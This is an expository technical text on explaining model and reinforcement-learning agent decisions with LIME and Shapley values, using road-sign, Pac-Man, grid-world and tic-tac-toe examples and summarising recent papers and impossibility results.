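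### Runs that disagree and kernels that are too narrow

LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same decision can produce different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this problem instability. Suppose each query about the two-condition agent fills the hidden features from one randomly chosen visited sign. With 100 equally weighted queries, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.09, so one run might give the arrow a coefficient of 0.17 and the next 0.33. With 5,000 queries, the standard error falls to about 0.01. Sokol and colleagues note that fixing the random seed makes the result reproducible. But every run then repeats the same sampling error, which hides the instability without reducing it.

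Too narrow a kernel can make the explanation useless, even though narrowing it should make the explanation more local and therefore more accurate. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on data about wines. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, because nearly all the weight fell on the original input and a constant fits a single point perfectly. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

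The road-sign example shows the same collapse. LIME's software normally fits its linear model by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With m queries for each of the four cases, the formula becomes

$$\beta = \frac{mq}{mq + \lambda} \cdot \frac{1}{2(1+q)}$$

The table uses 5,000 queries in total and λ = 1.

| Kernel width σ | Weight q of a variant with one feature hidden | Coefficient, no penalty | Coefficient, ridge penalty |
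|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.06 (¾√2) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.50 | 0.00 |

As the kernel narrows, the coefficients first almost double and then vanish, while the agent stays the same.

Gaudel and colleagues fixed this with s-LIME, which lets parts be partly on, so an image patch can fade towards black instead of disappearing. s-LIME draws all its variants close to the original and weights them equally, so σ controls how far the samples lie from the original instead of how much they count. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each part. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, s-LIME's linear model explained 79% of the variation in the network's output near the input (R² = 0.79), compared with 31% for LIME.

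The repair does little for models whose output changes in jumps, such as decision trees. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a very local s-LIME explanation consists of zeros. An agent whose visible output is only "left" or "right" has the same problem, so s-LIME can help only if the analyst can see action probabilities that vary smoothly. s-LIME also needs inputs that can change gradually. A word can only be kept or removed, and Gaudel and colleagues say their method cannot handle text.

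### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed the many proposed improvements to LIME in *Which LIME should I trust?* and sorted LIME's problems into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. They warn that the problems are connected. For instance, a more local explanation may take longer to compute. Three recent proposals, all tested on models for tabular data, change different steps of the procedure.

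*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) changes both the sampling and the fitted model. LIME draws variants from the whole range of the data and then gives the distant ones little weight, which wastes most of the queries. The paper's method, HF-LIME, draws variants from a ball around the input, with distances distributed according to the kernel. It then fits a piecewise linear model, whose slope can change at several points along each feature.

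They compared the methods on five data sets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths, measuring the typical gap between the surrogate's predicted probability and the classifier's. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. An earlier method called LEMON, which samples from the same kind of ball but keeps the linear model, cut the error by 47%. Better sampling alone therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and it keeps the explanation as easy to read as LIME's.

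LIME's errors at its default width were sometimes very large. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, its error was 0.985, whereas always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. In the same case, HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228.

LIME also has trouble when a model is confident over a wide region, because all the variants near the input then lead to the same decision and provide almost no information for the fit. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for the boundary where the decision changes. It takes 150 points around the input, pushes each one just far enough to flip the model's decision, and then pushes it back until the decision flips again. This yields pairs of points on either side of the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to them serves as the explanation.

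Across 18 combinations of data set and neural network, ABLE's best version had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. That version uses the network's gradients, so it is not a black-box method. The version that needs only queries reached 0.831 and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. The comparison also favours ABLE by an unknown amount, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and a model is easier to imitate in a smaller neighbourhood.

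They measured stability by adding slight noise to the input and checking how much the five most important features overlapped with the original five. The average overlap was 0.878 for LIME and between 0.901 and 0.932 for the versions of ABLE. LIME did very poorly in some cases, with an overlap of only 0.311 for one network that classified types of forest cover.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replaced the linear model with a decision tree that has gradual rather than sharp splits. The tree imitated a neural network better than the linear model did on seven of eight data sets. For California house prices, R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960. But for house prices in Ames, Iowa, it fell from 0.865 to 0.713, and on all eight data sets the explanations varied more from run to run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this extra variation may help users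 find a more faithful explanation. Users would have to run the method many times and have a way to recognise the best result, but most will look at only one run.

All three papers evaluate a surrogate mainly by how well it imitates the model. This is a useful check, but it cannot be used to choose the kernel width. For the two-condition agent, the weighted R² of the unpenalised fit is 2/(2 + q), which rises from two-thirds with equal weights to almost 1 as the kernel narrows. The fit improves because the case with both features hidden loses almost all its weight. Someone who wants to know how the agent behaves when the whole sign is unreadable needs that case, even if the surrogate fits it badly.

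### From single decisions to rules for Pac-Man

A LIME explanation covers one state, but an agent may pass through thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing people a small set of explanations, chosen so that together they cover the most important features. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up LIME's weights over many decisions and uses the totals to search for rules that describe an agent.

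The researchers trained agents on six Pac-Man levels and five simulated driving tasks, such as merging onto a highway. They ran each agent for 600 episodes, logged its states and actions, and applied LIME to a sample of those decisions. For each action, they summed each feature's weights, with separate totals for taking the action and for avoiding it.

Tappler and colleagues then used the totals to guide RIPPER, a program that learns rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". RIPPER builds a rule by adding one condition at a time, normally picking the one that best separates the states where the agent took the action from the rest. The researchers multiplied this measure of separation by the feature's summed LIME weight, so that conditions on features with large weights were more likely to enter a rule. They kept rules that were at least 90% accurate and applied in at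 least 1% of cases. For rules about avoiding an action, they also used the agent's internal estimates of the return from each action, which someone with only black-box access would not have.

Next, they extended the rules by symmetry. A Pac-Man rule about going north yielded three more rules about the other directions, and a rule about changing to the left lane yielded one about the right lane. They then forced the agent to follow each extended set of rules and measured its reward. If the reward rose significantly, they concluded that the agent had learned to act well in one situation but not in its mirror image. Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed such a weakness, depending on the task. One successful rule barred Pac-Man from going north if there was a wall and no food in that direction.

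Combining the useful rule sets raised the average reward from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6 on the full-size Pac-Man level and from 48.1 to 193.8 on one highway task. Training the agents for twice as long gave only 1,552.4 and 74.3.

These gains show that the whole procedure can improve an agent, but they provide little evidence about LIME itself. Much of the benefit may come from the symmetries, which people supplied. Tappler and colleagues compared their rules with random ones of similar length and content, and the random rules found more weaknesses in three of the five driving tasks. That comparison tests the value of the symmetries but not of LIME, because the random rules also used information from the rules that LIME helped produce.

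Another of their results, from a comparison of Pac-Man agents trained with DQN and PPO, comes closer to explaining behaviour. The PPO agents chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into ones that could kill them. The rules mined from both kinds of agent frequently included conditions about ghosts, but the PPO rules seldom included whether a ghost was vulnerable. On the small level, the figure for vulnerability conditions was 0.21 for PPO and 0.60 for DQN. The rules fit the observed behaviour, although RIPPER might have found the same difference from the logs alone.

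Some of the LIME weights may also be unreliable. The Pac-Man agents receive the direction of the nearest food as four separate yes-or-no features, one for each direction. LIME for tables alters each feature independently, so it can query the agent about states in which the nearest food lies both north and south, or in no direction. The agent's answers to these queries affect the totals, and therefore the rules.

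Tappler and colleagues did not report a run without LIME, so LIME's contribution to their results is unknown. Repeating the rule mining with every LIME weight set to 1 would measure it.

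## Shapley values: dividing one output among the inputs

For the two-condition agent, LIME's coefficients ranged from 0.25 to 0.5 depending on the kernel width, which the analyst has to choose. Shapley values seem to avoid this problem, because a short list of fairness rules determines them completely. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. To explain a model, analysts treat the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

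### Three parties in a parliament

A coalitional game has a set of players, F, and a characteristic function, v. A coalition K is any subset of the players, and v(K) is the payoff its members could obtain without the others.

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a parliament with 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. A coalition's payoff is 1 if it can pass a vote and 0 if it can't. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can.

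We can find each party's share by having the parties join a coalition one at a time. Whichever party joins second turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and the third adds nothing. There are six possible orders, and each party comes second in two of them, so each gets one third of the voting power, even Party C with its 2 seats.

In general, a player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining, over all n! orders O of the n players:

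$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\big[v(B_i^O \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^O)\big]$$

Here $B_i^O$ is the set of players who come before i in the order O. Many orders put the same players before i, so we can group them and sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{K \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of K precede i. For party A, the coalitions {B} and {C} each have weight 1/6, and A adds 1 to each. The empty coalition and {B, C} each have weight 1/3, but A adds nothing to them. The total is again 1/3.

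Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to v(F) − v(∅), the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty one.
2. Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
3. Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
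4. Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Without nullity, splitting the payoff equally among all the players would also satisfy the axioms. An alternative, the Banzhaf value, weights all coalitions equally. In the parliament it gives each party ½, which adds up to 1.5 and violates efficiency.

### The road sign as a game

For a model, v(K) is the output when the features in K keep their current values and the analyst hides the rest; for an agent, this output can be the probability of the chosen action. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between the current output and the average output. Such games can also involve an expected return, a value estimate or the parts of a prompt, but each of these needs its own characteristic function.

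At the sign (right, 10), the players are the arrow and the distance, and the output is the probability of turning right. With two players there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_{\text{arrow}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{arrow}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{distance})\big]$$

| Agent and replacement | Both hidden | Only arrow kept | Only distance kept | Both kept | Attribution (arrow, distance) |
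|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow agent, marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Distance agent, marginal | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.5) |
| Two-condition agent, marginal | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| All three agents, conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

Each set of attributions adds up to 0.5, because each agent's probability of turning right is 1 here and averages 0.5 over the signs it visits. As before, only marginal replacement separates the agents. Conditional replacement gives half the credit for the arrow agent's turn to the distance, which that agent ignores.

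### Estimating the values with fewer queries

The exact formula uses the value of every coalition of features, and n features form 2ⁿ coalitions. For the sepsis policy's 47 features, that is about 141 trillion coalitions. Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so in practice people estimate them.

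In one method, the analyst draws a random order of the features and a random state from the log, then switches that state's features to their present values one at a time, in that order. The change in output at each switch is one sample of that feature's contribution. Each draw takes n + 1 queries for n features and yields one sample per feature. For the two-condition agent, the arrow's sample is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. After 100 draws, the estimate of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.04.

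The other common estimator, KernelSHAP, is a modified LIME. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and weights each coalition by

$$w(K) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|K|}\,|K|\,(n-|K|)}$$

With ten features, a coalition that keeps one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while one that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Hiding all but one feature therefore gets as much weight as hiding only one, whereas LIME's kernel gives little weight to variants far from the original. The weight is infinite when K is empty or contains every feature, which forces the fit to be exact there. Software can impose this exact fit as a constraint or, as *shapr* (2025) describes, replace infinity with a large number such as a million.

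On the road-sign task, the constraints fix the intercept at 0.5 and the sum of the two coefficients at 0.5. The two-condition agent's features have the same effect in the two remaining cases, so each coefficient is 0.25. LIME's equal-weight fit had the same coefficients but a lower intercept, so it predicted a probability of 0.875 for a turn that the agent makes with certainty.

KernelSHAP samples coalitions when there are too many to evaluate. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, showed that its estimates converge to the true values, but could not prove them unbiased for a finite sample. They also built a provably unbiased version and ran both 250 times on one prediction from census income data. The original had almost no bias and much less variance, so they recommend keeping it. They found that it converges faster if every sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the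 coalition that keeps exactly the features the first one hides.

### What the function uses or what the data reveal

Drawing more samples won't determine whether to use conditional or marginal replacement. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, they assumed that the features were independent and used marginal replacement as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

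Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this was a mistake because the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. Their main example has the same structure as the arrow agent. A function returns its first input and ignores the second, and the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, conditional replacement gives each input a Shapley value of 0.25.

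Their argument is causal. They distinguish an object's real feature from the number fed into the algorithm. However the real features affect one another on the road, only the numbers fed in cause the output. To measure the effect of one number, we should set it and let the others vary as they usually do, which is marginal replacement. Conditional replacement mixes that effect with what we can infer from the number about the other inputs.

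Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reached a similar view. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional replacement also gave credit to the other seven. They point out that if a regulator has banned a feature, such credit could make a model appear to use it when it doesn't.

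They also found that conditional values break down when features are continuous. If every value in the data is unique, fixing any single feature leaves only the case being explained. The first feature in the order then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data gave all ten features identical attributions. Many agents read continuous sensors, so an analyst who wants conditional values for them has to smooth or model the data, and the attributions depend on the method used.

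In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional replacement. Like Hooker and Mentch, they object to querying a model on unrealistic inputs. They compared conditional and marginal replacement on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features. In 1% of the cases, the first five features disagreed with the other fifteen. A model called an isolation forest learned to detect these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation had to give the five largest attributions to those five features. Marginal replacement failed for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two thirds when the data had more noise. Conditional replacement failed far less often.

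This standard is based on how the outliers arose, so it suits someone studying the data better than someone studying the forest. In another experiment, they predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its conditional Shapley value in a single fixed model. Conditional values therefore measure how informative a feature is, as retraining does, and the objection that Fisher and colleagues raised against retraining applies to them too.

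A fairness example from Frye and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion from the example of the obedient model. They trained a network to predict from census data who earns over $50,000, then adjusted it to stop depending on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Marginal replacement gave sex an attribution of zero in the adjusted network, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks. The zero correctly describes the function, but it doesn't mean that the predictions have become fairer.

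Conditional values give the same explanation to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Frye and colleagues consider this a strength, but it is a weakness for an owner who wants to know what the three vehicles will do when the signs rust. The analyst can compute these values from the log alone, by averaging the agent's recorded actions over matching signs. The three agents' logs are identical, so their conditional values are too.

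In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between marginal and conditional replacement a catch-22. With marginal replacement, a developer can hide discrimination from the explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates. With conditional replacement, the result depends on which features the analyst counts as players. Suppose each road sign also gave the distance in kilometres. There would then be three players, any one of which reveals the whole sign, and the arrow's attribution would fall from 1/4 to 1/6 although the agent had not changed.

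*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, letting hidden features respond to the kept ones only where the kept ones cause them. Here this gives the same results as marginal replacement, because the junction's location determines both the arrow and the distance, and neither affects the other. In general, the analyst needs to know the causal relations among the features.

### What the axioms leave open

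For a given game, Shapley values are the only method that satisfies the axioms, and supporters often recommend them for this reason. However, someone must first turn the model into a game, which includes choosing how to hide features. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless in practice, because each way of hiding features produces its own unique answer.

The arrow agent never uses the distance, yet conditional replacement gives the distance a Shapley value of 0.25. As Janzing and colleagues explain, this breaks no axiom. Nullity requires a value of zero only for null players, and the distance is not a null player in the conditional game, because adding it to the empty coalition raises v from ½ to 1.

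Sundararajan and Najmi propose hiding features by switching them to their values in one chosen comparison case. They call this method Baseline Shapley and give a separate uniqueness proof for it. If the comparison is (left, 2), the attributions are (1, 0) for the arrow agent, (0, 1) for the distance agent and (0.5, 0.5) for the two-condition agent. These attributions explain why the vehicle turns right here but left at the second junction. That is a more natural question than why the probability is 1 and not ½, because none of these agents ever turns right with probability ½. Kumar and colleagues raise the same problem about averages in general. A single comparison case makes the question clear, but the analyst still has to choose the case.

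Kumar and colleagues also question linearity, which a game theory textbook they quote describes as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. It works well for linear models. If the model is $\beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_nx_n$ and the features are independent, feature i gets

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

In a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its slope times the difference between its value and its average. This is easier to interpret than LIME's comparison between the inside and outside of a box.

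When a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, Shapley values divide the output equally among them, whatever their values. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. This is defensible because hiding either input reduces the expected output to zero. But the equal shares don't show that adding 1 to the smaller input would raise the output by 10, while adding 1 to the larger would raise it by only 0.1.

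The sign of an attribution can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues consider a score of $2 - (x-1)^2$, where x follows a standard normal distribution. A person with x = 1 gets a score of 2, against an average of 0, so x has an attribution of +2. That person might try to score higher by raising x, but 1 is already the best possible value.

Interactions cause a similar loss of information. Suppose a fourth vehicle turns right if the arrow points right or the distance is 10, and left otherwise. It behaves like the other three on every visited sign. With marginal replacement, its attributions are (0.25, 0.25), the same as for the two-condition agent, which turns right only if both conditions hold. If one feature becomes unreadable at the first junction and the agent receives a random value from the log instead, the fourth vehicle still always turns right, but the two-condition agent does so only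 half the time. Averaging over the coalitions removes this difference from the Shapley values. The coalition values still show it, and an analyst who has already computed them could report them.

### A decisive feature that scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva have gone further and argued that exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two yes-or-no features, where all four possible inputs are equally likely.

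| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

At (1, 1), feature 1 alone determines the output, which is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, whatever the value of feature 2. But the Shapley value of feature 1 is 0 and that of feature 2 is 0.25. Adding feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. Marginal and conditional replacement give the same result here because the features are independent.

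The critics judge Shapley values by whether they reflect relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their present values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva showed that a relevant feature can score zero, an irrelevant one can have a nonzero score, and both can happen in the same explanation.

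Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what they are used for. The 0.25 for feature 2 is correct as a statement about averages, because learning feature 2 alone raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. But people who read it as the importance of feature 2 to this output will look for the cause in the wrong feature.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges that the examples could be criticized as tiny and contrived, and answers that the number of counterexamples is already very large. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds a proof that misleading cases exist among Boolean functions with any number of variables, but the proof doesn't show how often they occur in trained models.

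The critics have since narrowed their objection. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead blamed the characteristic function and kept Shapley's formula. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from database research, likewise proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value as a remedy.

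Létoffé and colleagues base their corrected scores on sufficiency. In a simple version, v(K) is 1 if K is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Feature 1 then gets the full credit of 1 and feature 2 gets nothing, as the critics want. But the correction doesn't help distinguish the vehicle that needs both conditions from the one that needs either, because both vehicles now get (0.5, 0.5).

The replacement dispute applies to it too. The arrow is relevant to the two-condition agent only because of (left, 10), a sign that doesn't exist. If we consider only visited signs, either feature alone guarantees the right turn for all three original agents, so they are indistinguishable again. In practice, the analyst also needs a logical description of the model or an exhaustive test to guarantee an output across all values of the hidden features. A sample of queries can establish sufficiency only for the inputs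 in the sample.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether people can infer from an attribution how a model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output (the efficiency axiom). It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values with marginal replacement meet both conditions. Conditional values do not, at least when features are correlated, because they give a share to distance, which the arrow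 agent does not use, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

Because of completeness, an attribution may not show how a model behaves near an input, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose a vehicle decides whether to brake from its distance to the car ahead. At 10 metres it brakes with probability 0.6, and its average probability over all distances is 0.4. The attribution must be 0.2, the difference between the two, whether braking becomes more or less likely as the gap shrinks to 9 metres. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has exactly that behaviour there and that number as its attribution. They build it by adjusting the model's outputs far from the input, which changes the average but not the nearby behaviour.

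Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, which ignores the model, does equally well.

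The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the comparison data lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the adjusted ones, as it is for reasonably large neural networks. The theorem does not apply if an analyst knows that the model is linear. It also does not apply to the road signs, which have two values per feature, although Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for discrete features that take more than a few values.

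Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. This is one of their answers to the objection that the theorem concerns the worst case, whereas training might produce better-behaved models.

They also ran experiments on eight standard data sets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test cases per network. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted how the output changed. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the features the output was sensitive to. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

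These results don't show that Shapley values are wrong as a division of the difference between an output and its average. Janzing and colleagues present them as such a division and consider them useful for understanding why an output is unusual. But they can mislead when used to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A value near zero doesn't justify that conclusion, as the decisive feature in Létoffé's example also shows.

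*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method, whether or not it uses Shapley values, can rank strongly correlated features in a way that is faithful, stable and complete. In the vehicle example, a faithful ranking puts the arrow first for the arrow agent and the distance first for the distance agent. If the owner retrains the vehicle and gets the other agent, which scores just as well, the ranking must either change, which makes it unstable, or stay the same, which makes it unfaithful to the new agent. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

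Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question before querying the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether a small change in the gap would affect braking, an analyst can feed the vehicle 20 nearby distances and check whether its braking changes. This takes far fewer queries than estimating Shapley values for dozens of features. But it requires query access and a question specific enough to test, and people often turn to attributions because they don't yet know which of an agent's inputs to ask about.

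## Shapley values for an agent's actions, returns and value estimates

Shapley values could divide several quantities among an agent's inputs, including the probability of the action it chose and the return that follows. Many agents also compute a value function, which estimates the return from each state, and this estimate can be divided too. Each quantity defines a different game and usually produces different attributions.

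The first researchers to explain reinforcement-learning agents with Shapley values mostly ran the SHAP software package on either the policy or the value function. They applied it to the policies of agents that controlled traffic signals or planned drone paths, and to the value functions of agents that handled power-grid emergencies. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argue in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that this work never examined what the Shapley values meant for an agent or explained the agent's performance.

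### What SHAP leaves out

A value function predicts the return of an agent that sees every feature. If hiding a feature from the value function lowers the prediction, the drop shows how useful the feature is for predicting the return, but not how much return the agent would lose without it.

Attributions for the policy describe the agent's choices, but a harmless change of action counts the same as a disastrous one. The action score in permutation importance has the same weakness.

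Beechey and colleagues also found technical problems in the earlier work. A study of traffic signals did not specify which states the replacement values came from. Several others explained the chosen action itself instead of its probability. This makes sense for a continuous action such as a steering angle, but not for a discrete one. If north is action 0, east is 1 and south is 2, an agent that goes north half the time and south the other half has an average action of 1, which means east.

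### Three characteristic functions

Their alternative, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), defines a separate characteristic function for each of behaviour, outcomes and predictions, normally with conditional replacement. As before, K is the set of features that stay visible in state s.

For behaviour, the function is the action's probability under conditional replacement, averaged as before over the visited states that match s on the visible features:

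$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(K) = \pi_{\text{cond}}(a \mid s_K)$$

Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that see only the features in K, this average comes closest to the agent's own policy in mean squared error. They therefore treat it as the best guess at how the agent would act with partial information.

For outcomes, the function is the expected return from s if the agent acts on that guess whenever it is in s and follows its normal policy everywhere else:

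$$v_{\text{outcome}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad \mu(a \mid s') = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{cond}}(a \mid s_K) & \text{if } s' = s\\ \pi(a \mid s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For predictions, the function averages the value estimate $\hat v$ over the matching states:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(K) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s'_K = s_K)\,\hat v(s')$$

A log and a value function are enough to compute this, whereas the outcome function takes reruns or a model of the environment.

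Applying the outcome function to the road signs gives the following attributions of the return, in points, with the arrow's share before the distance's.

| Agent | First sign, conditional | First sign, marginal | Second sign, conditional | Second sign, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow agent | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | (5, 0) |
| Distance agent | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 5) |
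| Two-condition agent | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |

Hiding the first sign does not lower the arrow agent's expected return, because that agent can finish the drive from either road. The other two agents fail if they turn left at the first sign, because they cannot handle the sign (right, 2). When the whole first sign is hidden, they turn left half the time, and their expected return drops from 8 to 3.

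Conditional replacement distinguishes the arrow agent from the other two when we explain outcomes, although it could not distinguish any of the three when we explained actions. It can do so because the rerun takes the vehicle down a road that is missing from the logs. Beechey and colleagues give both features zero credit at the first junction because the two routes are equally long. This holds only for a vehicle that can drive both routes.

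### A grid where north is always best

The 2023 paper's simplest example is a grid two squares wide and three squares high. The agent starts in either bottom square, loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the top row. It always moves north, which is the best action everywhere. The two features are the agent's x and y coordinates.

Going north from a bottom square gives a return of 8, and going north from a middle square gives a return of 9. The agent visits all four squares equally often, so someone who knows neither coordinate would predict 8.5.

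Now take state 1, the bottom-left square. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8. If we already know the column, the prediction is still 8.5, and learning the row again lowers it to 8. The attribution to y is therefore

$$\phi_y = \tfrac12(8 - 8.5) + \tfrac12(8 - 8.5) = -0.5$$

The agent goes north from this square whichever coordinates it sees, so its actual return is always 8. Both coordinates therefore get a Shapley value of zero in the outcome game.

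The −0.5 correctly describes how the row affects a forecast, and Beechey and colleagues do not treat it as a miscalculation. But an engineer who read it as a measure of performance might conclude that the position sensor was hurting the agent, when the agent does not need the sensor.

### Noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), an optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent. If a loss is worth −1 and a draw 0, the agent's expected return is zero from every position it reaches.

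Beechey and colleagues examine a position in which the opponent has two noughts in a line and will win unless the agent takes the bottom-centre square. The Shapley values for the agent's value estimate are zero for all nine squares. This is correct, because every position has the same value and so no square helps predict the result, but it doesn't explain why the agent avoided losing.

Shapley values for the outcome give the largest attributions to the opponent's two noughts. If the agent couldn't see them, it would be less likely to block and would lose some games that it now draws.

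Explaining the value function gave credit to an irrelevant coordinate in the grid example and no credit to the decisive squares in this one. Beechey and colleagues chose both examples for their simplicity, but few real tasks have a constant policy or value. They therefore also compared value-function and outcome attributions in every state of a random 80-state grid, and found a persistent difference.

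### Hiding features in one state or in all of them

The outcome function above is local, since the agent lacks features only in the state under explanation. The 2023 paper also has a global version, in which the agent lacks them in every state:

$$v_{\text{global}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cond}}(\cdot \mid s_K)}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Here the agent acts on partial information at every step of the rerun. Beechey and colleagues average the resulting Shapley values over the visited states to get one score per feature.

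A second grid shows how the two versions differ. The agent can start in the bottom-left square, where the way north is blocked, so it must go east and then north three times to reach the goal. Its normal return from there is 6. An agent that knew neither coordinate would go east only one time in seven, because that is how often east is the right move along its usual routes. It would need seven attempts on average to leave the square and would lose 7 points doing so.

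In the local version, the agent sees normally after leaving that square and earns 7 from there, so its return is −7 + 7 = 0. In the global version, it keeps bumping into the right-hand wall on its way north, so it earns only 6.5 after leaving the square and its return is −0.5.

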